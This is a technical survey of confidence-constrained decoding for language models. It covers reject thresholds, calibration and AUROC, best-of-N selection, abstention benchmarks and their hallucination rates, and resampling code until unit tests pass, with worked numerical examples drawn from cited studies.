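# Confidence-constrained decoding: rejecting and selecting language model answers by estimated reliability

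## Samples, confidence scores and thresholds

Confidence-constrained decoding uses estimates of reliability to determine which of a language model's answers the user sees. The system samples one or more answers to a question and gives each a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It then uses the scores to reject answers, choose one, or return nothing. Fewer mistakes reach the user, but the system needs more computing time or leaves some questions unanswered. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

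The option of declining to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for pattern recognition systems, which is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended the reject option to deep networks.

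### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so more than a third of runs begin with something other than looking up the order. Before softmax, the raw scores are divided by a setting called temperature.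 At temperature 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2.0 it falls to 0.453.

The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text, so one different draw early on can change the reasoning in the rest of the answer. Even greedy decoding varies on ordinary servers. In 2025 Horace He ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, which he reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differed because of server load. The number of requests that a server handles together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

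A candidate is one complete answer sampled from the model for a question, including any reasoning. Drawing many candidates only helps if at least one is correct, and pass@N is the probability of this for N candidates. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, pass@N equals 1 − (1 − p)^N.

An average solve rate can mislead because problems vary in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct, would be 96%. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more samples, pass@N climbs to 98%. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and is also called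 self-consistency, stays near 43%, so it picks a wrong answer more than half the time even though the samples usually include a correct one.

### Where the score comes from

A confidence score can be any number that tends to rise with the chance that a candidate is correct. The score that takes the least computation is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the candidate. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.405 and a geometric mean of 0.74. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) add up the log-probabilities of only the answer tokens, leaving out the reasoning.

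Other scores measure how sharp the whole distribution is at each position, regardless of which token was sampled. The simplest takes the log of the highest probability at each position and averages it over the response. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four measures of this kind on five models and found that all of them give digits, symbols and punctuation higher certainty than ordinary words. An answer full of formulas can therefore look more certain than one in prose even when it is no more likely to be correct.

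Agreement between samples can serve as a confidence score without access to the model's probabilities. If seven of ten candidates end with the answer "42", each of the seven gets a score of 0.7. The weakness is that a mistake the model makes repeatedly also gets a high score.

The model can also be asked how confident it is, and may write "I am 80% sure". In a variant called P(True), the model grades its own answer 0 or 1, and the probability of the token "1" is the score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, which is negligible next to an answer of several hundred tokens.

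A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. It is trained on answers whose correctness is known. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe as a teacher to improve the confidence estimates that reasoning models state in words.

The last source is a verifier, which is anything outside the sampling step that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. A reward model, which developers train to score the quality of candidates, is also a verifier. Verifiers can add information that the answering model never had, as a unit test does by running the program, but they don't always. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, were marked correct by at least six of eight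 language model judges, and a ninth judge would probably not have helped much with those answers.

### Four decision rules

A score does nothing until a rule acts on it. Four rules cover most of what people build:

1. Threshold one answer. Draw one candidate and score it. If the score reaches the acceptance threshold, return the candidate; if not, abstain.
2. Resample until acceptance. Draw candidates one after another and return the first that reaches the threshold. If the budget runs out, abstain.
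3. Best-of-N. Draw N candidates, score all of them, and return the one with the highest score.
4. Filter, then vote. Draw N candidates, discard those below the threshold, and return the most common final answer among the rest.

Thresholding one answer and resampling can both abstain by design. Best-of-N returns the best candidate even when all of them are bad, unless the designer adds a threshold for the winner. Filtering and voting abstains only when no candidate passes the filter, or when no answer reaches a minimum share of the votes, if the designer sets one.

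The rules also differ in what they compare. Best-of-N compares only candidates for the same question, so subtracting 0.3 from every score on a hard question doesn't change which candidate wins. A threshold on a single answer applies the same cutoff to easy and hard questions. Resampling and filtering need scores that can be compared both between candidates and across questions. If all candidates for a question get the same score, resampling can't use the score to choose among them, and either returns the first draw or uses the whole budget and abstains.

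Filtering responses before a vote can work where weighting each vote by its confidence score fails. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses. Four share the same wrong answer and have a score of 1 each, and the one right response has a score of 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, yet the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2. A filter with a threshold of 1.5 would have left only the right response, but using it requires knowing where to set the threshold.

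### Answer rate, selective accuracy and a warning about "coverage"

Evaluating a system that may abstain requires two figures. Its answer rate is the share of questions it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, its answer rate is 60% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Neither figure is much use alone because, as Jurayj and colleagues point out, a system can raise its accuracy by answering very rarely. Raising the threshold usually lowers the answer rate and raises selective accuracy. Much of the literature reports selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy, and plots it against the answer rate as a risk-coverage curve.

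Geifman and El-Yaniv held the error on ImageNet, a photo-labelling benchmark, to 2% while answering on almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives a recent language model example, in which accepting every answer gives an accuracy of 81%. A trained confidence component with a threshold of 0.5 raises accuracy to 95% and keeps 76% of the correct answers, which implies an answer rate of about 65%. A separate XGBoost classifier, which ranks the answers less well, reaches 91% accuracy at an implied answer rate of about 61%. The trained component therefore has both higher accuracy and a higher answer rate, while changing the threshold alone would normally raise one and lower the other.

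Readers who go to the papers should watch the word "coverage", which has at least three meanings.

- In selective prediction, coverage is the answer rate.
- In work on repeated sampling, Iyengar's included, it is pass@N.
- In Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, the system returns a set of answers, and coverage means that the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

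"Coverage" can mean either the answer rate or pass@N. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate but doesn't change pass@N, so two papers can report different trends in "coverage" without contradicting each other.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across bins of answers with similar scores, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC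 of 1.

The ten invented answers below show how the two can differ. The inflated score is 0.8 plus a fifth of the original score. The only change in the last column is that A is now wrong and D is right.

| Answer | Score | Inflated score | Correct? | Correct, if A is a confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | yes | no |
| B | 0.90 | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.97 | yes | yes |
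| D | 0.70 | 0.94 | no | yes |
| E | 0.60 | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| F | 0.40 | 0.88 | no | no |
| G | 0.30 | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| H | 0.15 | 0.83 | no | no |
| I | 0.10 | 0.82 | no | no |
| J | 0.05 | 0.81 | no | no |

When the original scores are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper five average 0.8 and four of those answers are correct, while the lower five average 0.2 and one is correct, so ECE is zero. There are 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher score in 22 of them, so AUROC is 0.88. If these are answers to ten different questions, a threshold of 0.8 returns A, B and C, all correct. If they are ten tries at one question, best-of-10 returns A.

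The inflated scores keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.88 and best-of-10 still returns A. But ECE rises to 0.40, and all ten answers now pass the threshold of 0.8, even though half of them are wrong. Anyone who has some questions with known answers can easily correct the threshold by raising it to 0.96, so that only A, B and C pass.

The confident error does more harm. On the original scores, ECE remains zero and AUROC falls only to 0.76, which would count as decent in many papers. But best-of-10 now returns a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.8, one in three accepted answers is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.92 leaves only A, which is wrong, so selective accuracy falls from 67% to zero. Iyengar proves more generally that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches that of the candidates at the very top of the score range, and how well the score ranks the candidates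 below them stops mattering.

Real models often resemble the inflated column. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331 for the model Microsoft-Decision-1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds the same combination of good ranking and high ECE in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. One likely cause is the training that turns base models into assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that this later training damages their calibration even when accuracy improves.

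Researchers disagree about how much calibration matters. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding when to answer, since a badly scaled score works as long as right answers outrank wrong ones. A flaw in ECE supports their view. If every answer gets the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, ECE is zero even though the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take nearly the opposite view and consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment. They also checked public reports on nine recent model families and found calibration figures in none. The disagreement looks smaller when one considers who sets the threshold. A team with a calibration set, meaning held-out questions with known answers, can use it to choose a threshold and needs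 only a good ranking. Someone who reads "90% sure" on a screen has no such set and needs answers with that label to be right about 90% of the time.

### Ranking questions or ranking answers

AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the hard question is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within either question, because the scores there are tied and best-of-10 would pick at random.

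*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula for overall AUROC, which is a weighted average of the AUROC within questions and the AUROC between them. In an experiment with one attempt per question, the within-question AUROC has zero weight. A good AUROC from such an experiment therefore supports using a threshold on single answers, but it is not evidence that best-of-N will work with the same confidence score.

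Confidence scores tend to be weak at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. On 1,019 questions with both right and wrong samples, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for its probe, 0.637 for agreement between samples and 0.596 for stated confidence. On a second set of 1,012 questions, agreement scored 0.669 and the probe 0.637. The drop from overall to within-task performance is not always large. Iyengar measured 0.79 overall and 0.75 within tasks for a verifier that scores software patches.

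To test selection, Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted votes by four different scores, on nine models and four datasets, and counted how many samples each score saved compared with a plain majority vote. A stated yes-or-no confidence had the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005, but with ten samples it saved only 10%, while P(True) saved 46% with an ECE of 0.030. P(True) was better at ranking responses to the same question, putting the correct one first in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 52.2% for the yes-or-no confidence.

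## One answer and one threshold: reasoning models on competition mathematics

Jurayj and colleagues tested the simplest decision rule, a confidence threshold on a single answer, on two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. With such models, the designer can choose the length of the working as well as the threshold, and the experiment varied both.

DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. Each model worked under reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. If a model produced the stop marker early, the software ignored it and added the word "Wait" to continue the reasoning. When the budget ran out, the software inserted the stop marker to force an answer. The models ran at temperature 0, so each model gave one candidate answer per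 problem at each budget.

The confidence score covers only the answer tokens, so an answer passes a threshold of 0.95 only if the model gave the whole three-digit answer a probability above 0.95. This score is usually biased against long answers, but here all the answers have the same number of tokens. The experiment compared thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95.

### What more thinking did

At a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose steadily with the thinking budget. At 0.95, models with a small budget answered few problems, but their accuracy on the ones they answered (selective accuracy) was very high. As the budget grew, they answered many more problems and selective accuracy fell.

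Jurayj and colleagues plotted the confidence of every answer at every budget to check whether more reasoning was leading the model away from right answers, as the fall in selective accuracy suggested. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even though newly solved problems kept joining the group and would be expected to lower the average. The fall in selective accuracy therefore needn't mean that the model had got worse, because more answers were now passing the threshold.

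Suppose that at 1,000 tokens three of the 30 answers pass the threshold and all three are right. At 8,000 tokens fifteen pass and thirteen are right, including the original three. Selective accuracy has dropped from 100% to 87%, but the system now gives ten more correct answers. It also gives two wrong answers to questions it would have declined to answer at 1,000 tokens, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is.

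The real figures also rest on very few answers. If a system answers three problems and gets all three right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Jurayj and colleagues warn against comparing selective accuracies directly between models or budgets, since each is an average over a different set of problems. They picked AIME because extra thinking helps most consistently there, so the effect may well be weaker on other questions.

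### Getting the threshold from the cost of an error

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) expected points. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so c/(1 + c) is the best threshold for a calibrated confidence score. This is Chow's 1970 rule with the penalties expressed as points.

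Jurayj and colleagues use three settings. Under "exam odds", a wrong answer loses no points, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. Under "Jeopardy odds", named after the wagers in the American quiz show, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the threshold is 1/2. Under "high-stakes odds", a wrong answer loses 20 points and the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952.

All of this assumes that the score is calibrated. If it is, 100 answers marked as 96% reliable gain 96 points and lose 80 under high-stakes odds, for a net score of 16. If only 80 of them are right, they gain 80 points and lose 400, for a net score of −320, whereas abstaining on all of them would have scored zero. Under Jeopardy odds, the same overconfidence cuts the score from 92 to 60, which is still better than abstaining. Overconfidence does the most damage when the penalty c for a wrong answer is high, which is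 also when thresholds matter most. Each percentage point of overstated confidence lowers the score by (1 + c)/100 points per answer, or 0.02 under Jeopardy odds and 0.21 under high-stakes odds.

The two models scaled about equally well under exam odds. Under Jeopardy odds, both did much better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered every question, and R1-32B did much better than s1-32B at the larger budgets. The models also differed under high-stakes odds at high thresholds. The gap arises because s1-32B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones less well than R1-32B's does.

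This difference shows up only when the models are allowed to abstain. Under Jeopardy odds, a model that answers every question with accuracy a scores 2a − 1, so two models with equal accuracy tie even though wrong answers are penalized.

Under Jeopardy odds, a threshold of 0.95 scores better than a threshold of 0, as would any cutoff that removes mostly wrong answers. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the model is overconfident, although it could be, since a calibrated score would need a threshold of only 0.5. Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 0.95 is the best threshold. They also leave the amount of compute out of the score, although anyone running a real system has to decide whether generating 7,000 more tokens is better than abstaining.

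### Average accuracy hides the marginal answer

Many designers don't know how much harm an error does, so they aim for a target accuracy instead. This is not quite the same as weighing errors by their harm, as a small example from Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) shows. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 100 grade-school mathematics problems by majority vote over four samples and got 62 right. A logistic regression then estimated the probability that each answer was correct from seven signals, including the winning answer's share of the vote, the number of distinct answers, and the length of the samples.

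Of the 50 answers with the highest estimates, 47 (94%) were right. Of the top 75, 53 were right. The last three columns of the table below show the scores for those counts under the three scoring rules.

| Answers returned | Correct | Wrong | Exam odds | Jeopardy odds | High-stakes odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 47 | 3 | 47 | 44 | −13 |
| Top 75 | 53 | 22 | 53 | 31 | −387 |
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 62 | 24 | −698 |

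A designer with a target of 70% could return the top 75 answers, since 53 out of 75 is 70.7%. But only six of the 25 answers added after the first cutoff are correct. Under Jeopardy odds those 25 lose a net 13 points, which the average hides because the first 50 are so accurate. A target accuracy constrains only the mean of the returned answers, whereas a threshold based on the points won and lost applies to the least certain answer returned.

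Under high-stakes odds, even the top 50 answers score below zero, because their 94% accuracy is just short of the 95.2% needed to break even. The data can't settle that case, since 47 correct out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 98%. Kaliaperumal also designed the confidence model after seeing which answers were right, and used the same 100 problems to fit and test it. Cross-validation kept each answer out of the data used to fit its own estimate, but he treats the result as exploratory until new data confirm it.

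### Choosing a threshold for a target accuracy

The standard method chooses the threshold on a calibration set. It sorts the set's answers by confidence, computes the selective accuracy at every possible cutoff, and takes the lowest cutoff that meets the target, which keeps the answer rate as high as possible. It then applies this fixed threshold to new questions.

Luo and colleagues tested this kind of procedure on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75%. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and tested them on another 1,273. They used three models, one trained with rewards for correctness alone (RLVR), one for correctness plus calibration (RLCR), and one for ranking right answers above wrong ones (RLSR). The models' accuracies were between 57% and 59% when they answered every question. The score was the confidence that each model output in words.

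The RLVR model did not reach the target at any threshold. Only 66.6% of the answers to which it gave the maximum confidence of 1.0 were correct. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, compressed its scores into the range from 0.38 to 0.62 but did not change their order, so the highest-scoring group was still 66.6% correct.

The RLCR model passed on the calibration set but failed on the test set. At a threshold of 0.95, it answered 1.7% of the calibration problems with a selective accuracy of 81.0%, and 1.4% of the test problems with a selective accuracy of 72.2%. At a threshold of 1.0, the RLSR model answered 3.0% of the problems in each set with a selective accuracy of 78.9%.

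Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that RLSR controls errors better, but the percentages look less decisive as counts. RLCR's result corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 18 on the test set, and one more would have raised it to 78%, above the 75% target. RLSR's 78.9% corresponds to 30 out of 38, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 89%. RLSR did answer about twice as many questions, and it also does better along most of the risk-coverage curve, which is stronger evidence than a single cutoff. But one threshold on this test can't show that either method reliably meets 75%.

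Some drop in accuracy from calibration to test should be expected anyway, because the search tries many cutoffs and keeps one that did well partly by luck. A strict threshold makes this worse because selective accuracy is estimated only from the accepted answers, and there are few of them. At an answer rate of 3%, estimating accuracy to within five percentage points would take roughly 290 accepted answers, and so nearly 10,000 calibration questions. Some methods add a safety margin that gives a provable limit on the error rate, but they need calibration data too.

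Meeting the target may not be worth much either. RLSR left 97% of the questions for someone else to answer, so a hospital where a doctor already reads every case would save very little.

### How current models use the option of not answering

In these experiments, a program outside the model compares a number with a threshold. Most chatbot users have no such program, so the model itself decides whether to answer or admit that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this decision, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The questions ask for specialist facts in areas such as law, health and software, and the models have no search tools. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but they leave the threshold to the model.

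The benchmark's net score uses Jeopardy odds: correct answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions. It also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer fully correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

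In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These models are all near the top of the field, and all got the same advice about abstaining.

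The published figures are enough to calculate selective accuracy for three of the models, if partly correct answers count as unanswered. Accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. The high-stakes column applies a loss of 20 to the same answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective accuracy | Jeopardy odds | High-stakes odds |
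|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17.3% | 79% | 48 | −281 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4.6% | 93% | 54 | −34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2.1% | 96% | 46 | +6 |

Each model ranks first under a different scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, so it wins when errors carry no penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon wins under Jeopardy odds, and Gemini 4 Argon is the only model that scores better than always abstaining when the penalty for an error is 20. The models might well abstain more if the instructions stated that penalty, so the last column shows their present behavior, not the best they could do.

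The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions has a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it learns ten of the facts on which it used to abstain, it has 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, and the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it makes no more mistakes and its selective accuracy improves. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate (59%, against 50% for GPT-6 Astra) could therefore reflect more guessing, more knowledge, or both.

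Calling these errors guesses is also an interpretation. An error adds to the rate even if the model had confidently learned a false fact, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A model can also get a perfect rate by never answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that this strategy would have earned a net score of 0 when the benchmark began in November 2025, placing fourth out of 36 models. The best score then was 4.8. A year later it is 54, on a revised set of questions from which Artificial Analysis has removed those that had become too easy.

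### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute models' tendency to guess, even when instructed not to, to the way benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the best confidence threshold is 0, meaning that a model should always answer. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, which trains the models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that score this way.

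Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same abilities, one of which abstains when it is unsure while the other always guesses. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions and a guess on the rest is right one time in ten, the guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model 60. Under Jeopardy odds, which subtract a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model drops to 28 and the abstaining model still scores 60. They conclude that a few extra hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guesses, and they want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

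The argument about incentives seems sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing they explain. Google's developers work in the same field with the same public benchmarks, and Gemini 4 Argon still has a rate of 4%, so a developer can evidently resist whatever pressure the leaderboards exert. Resisting may lower a model's ranking, since Argon gives fewer correct answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and would rank below it on a test that counted only correct answers.

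At least one prominent ranking has moved toward what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. In the example above, the honest model would earn 11 of these 15 points and the guesser 6.4. The index gives another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam that still doesn't penalize wrong answers.

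Penalties don't suit every task, though. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives for factual questions, where a model should never make something up, but notes that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. The penalty c is small when failures are easy to spot. A program that fails its tests has used some computing time and the model can try again, whereas a wrong date in a legal brief may go unnoticed until it does harm.

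## Resampling code until the tests pass

A coding system can run the programs it writes, so it can resample until one passes all the unit tests. These are small checks that compare the program's output with the expected output. The tests are the verifier, and the score is either pass or fail. Given enough attempts, a cheap model might seem able to match an expensive one.

Resampling code until the tests pass doesn't guarantee a correct program, because incorrect programs can pass too. One exercise in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote one that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 comes back as 2. The program still passes because the benchmark's tests for this exercise contain only integers.

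### What a pass is worth

Let p be the chance that a sampled program is correct, t the chance that the tests accept a correct program (the true accept rate), and f the chance that they accept a wrong one (the false accept rate). One draw gives a program that is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It gives an accepted program of either kind with probability

s = tp + f(1 − p).

The system returns a correct program on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail the tests and draw k is correct and passes. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding up the first N draws gives the formula in Iyengar's paper:

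success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes within N draws, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the chance that a passing program is correct. It doesn't depend on N, so more sampling can't raise the success rate above a/s, the precision ceiling. With no limit on N, the system needs 1/s draws on average, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) also derive in *ROC-n-reroll*.

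The ceiling is easier to work out in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, so if t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it multiplies them by nine. On a question with p = 0.3, the odds go from 3:7 to 27:7, and the ceiling is 79%. On a question with p = 0.02, they go from 2:98 to 18:98, and the ceiling is 16%, so a program that passes the same tests is still probably wrong. For a pass on the harder question to be 95% reliable with t still at 0.9, the tests would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong programs.

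The harder question takes 8.6 draws on average, compared with 2.9 for the easier one. It would take 56 if the tests never accepted a wrong program. Imperfect tests need fewer draws here only because the search usually ends early on a wrong program.

The derivation assumes that the draws for a given question are independent and that p, t and f stay the same across them. Separate samples from one prompt fit this assumption well. It breaks if the system shows the model its earlier attempts, asks for ten different solutions in one response, or lets the model read a failed test and edit the program. These methods may well raise p, but editing a program to pass particular tests can also raise f, since the program can end up fitted only to those tests. Iyengar also warns that the formula does not account for dependence between duplicate or near-duplicate candidates, which could bias its forecasts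 at large N.

### Why accuracy falls as the system answers more

Suppose half the questions have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.02, with the same tests as before. The last column uses Jeopardy odds.

| Draws allowed | Answer rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Selective accuracy | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 63% | 6 |
| 4 | 60.0% | 35.2% | 24.8% | 59% | 10 |
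| 20 | 95.7% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 49% | −2 |
| No limit | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 47% | −5 |

Selective accuracy falls from 63% to 47% because resampling changes which questions get an answer. On any given question, an accepted program is as reliable as before. With one draw, three-quarters of the answers are to the easier questions, which produce a passing program more often. With further draws, more of the harder questions get answers, and most of those answers are wrong.

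A run of failures is therefore evidence that the question is hard. In this example, a program that passes the tests on the first draw is correct 63% of the time, and one that passes after nineteen failed draws is correct 16% of the time. Counting the failed draws would give a system a better confidence score than the pass alone, without extra sampling or testing.

### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit resampling. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python problems, because both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many additional hidden tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether a program was really correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Command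 Light, a weak model, wrote 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ because its programs rarely passed.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the error rate fell roughly linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so these models can't match GPT-4o however many times they resample. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

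The extended tests have flaws too. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a fault in how the benchmark compared large numbers. They also note that some tasks don't specify what should happen in unusual cases. For example, one HumanEval exercise expects an empty list for an empty input, and some programs fail only because they raise an error instead.

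A model with a lower p has a lower ceiling even if its wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests. They suggest that weaker models do worse because they understand the tasks less well, but the trend can be explained without this.

The original HumanEval tests seem to be worse at catching wrong programs from more capable models. Iyengar measured the tests' false accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers mostly use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Iyengar uses it for the false accept rate, while the main comparison by Stroebl and colleagues uses it for the share of passing programs that are wrong.

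A model can have a higher false accept rate than another and still have a smaller share of wrong programs among those that pass. Suppose a strong model writes correct programs 87% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, they have GPT-4o's and Vicuna's false accept rates respectively, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 4% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's wrong programs are much more likely to pass the tests, but it writes far fewer of them.

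### How many attempts to allow

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored zero. They shuffled each HumanEval task's 200 samples 1,000 times and averaged the score for every limit on attempts up to 200.

With no penalty, more attempts never hurt. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At a high enough penalty, the best limit is zero. These results exclude the cost of computing, which would lower the best limit further.

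A simple mathematical model in their appendix shows where the limit comes from. It sorts tasks into easy and hard, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have p = 0.87, while hard tasks have p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, the ceiling is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones.

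If a wrong program loses c points, an attempt gains points on average only when the task's ceiling is above c/(1 + c), the same break-even threshold as for a single answer. When the penalty is above about 0.6, every attempt at a hard task loses points on average. The system isn't told which tasks are hard, so it should keep trying only while enough of the unsolved tasks are still likely to be easy. With these values, the best limit is three attempts at a penalty of 0.7, two at 1, one at 2, and none at 10.

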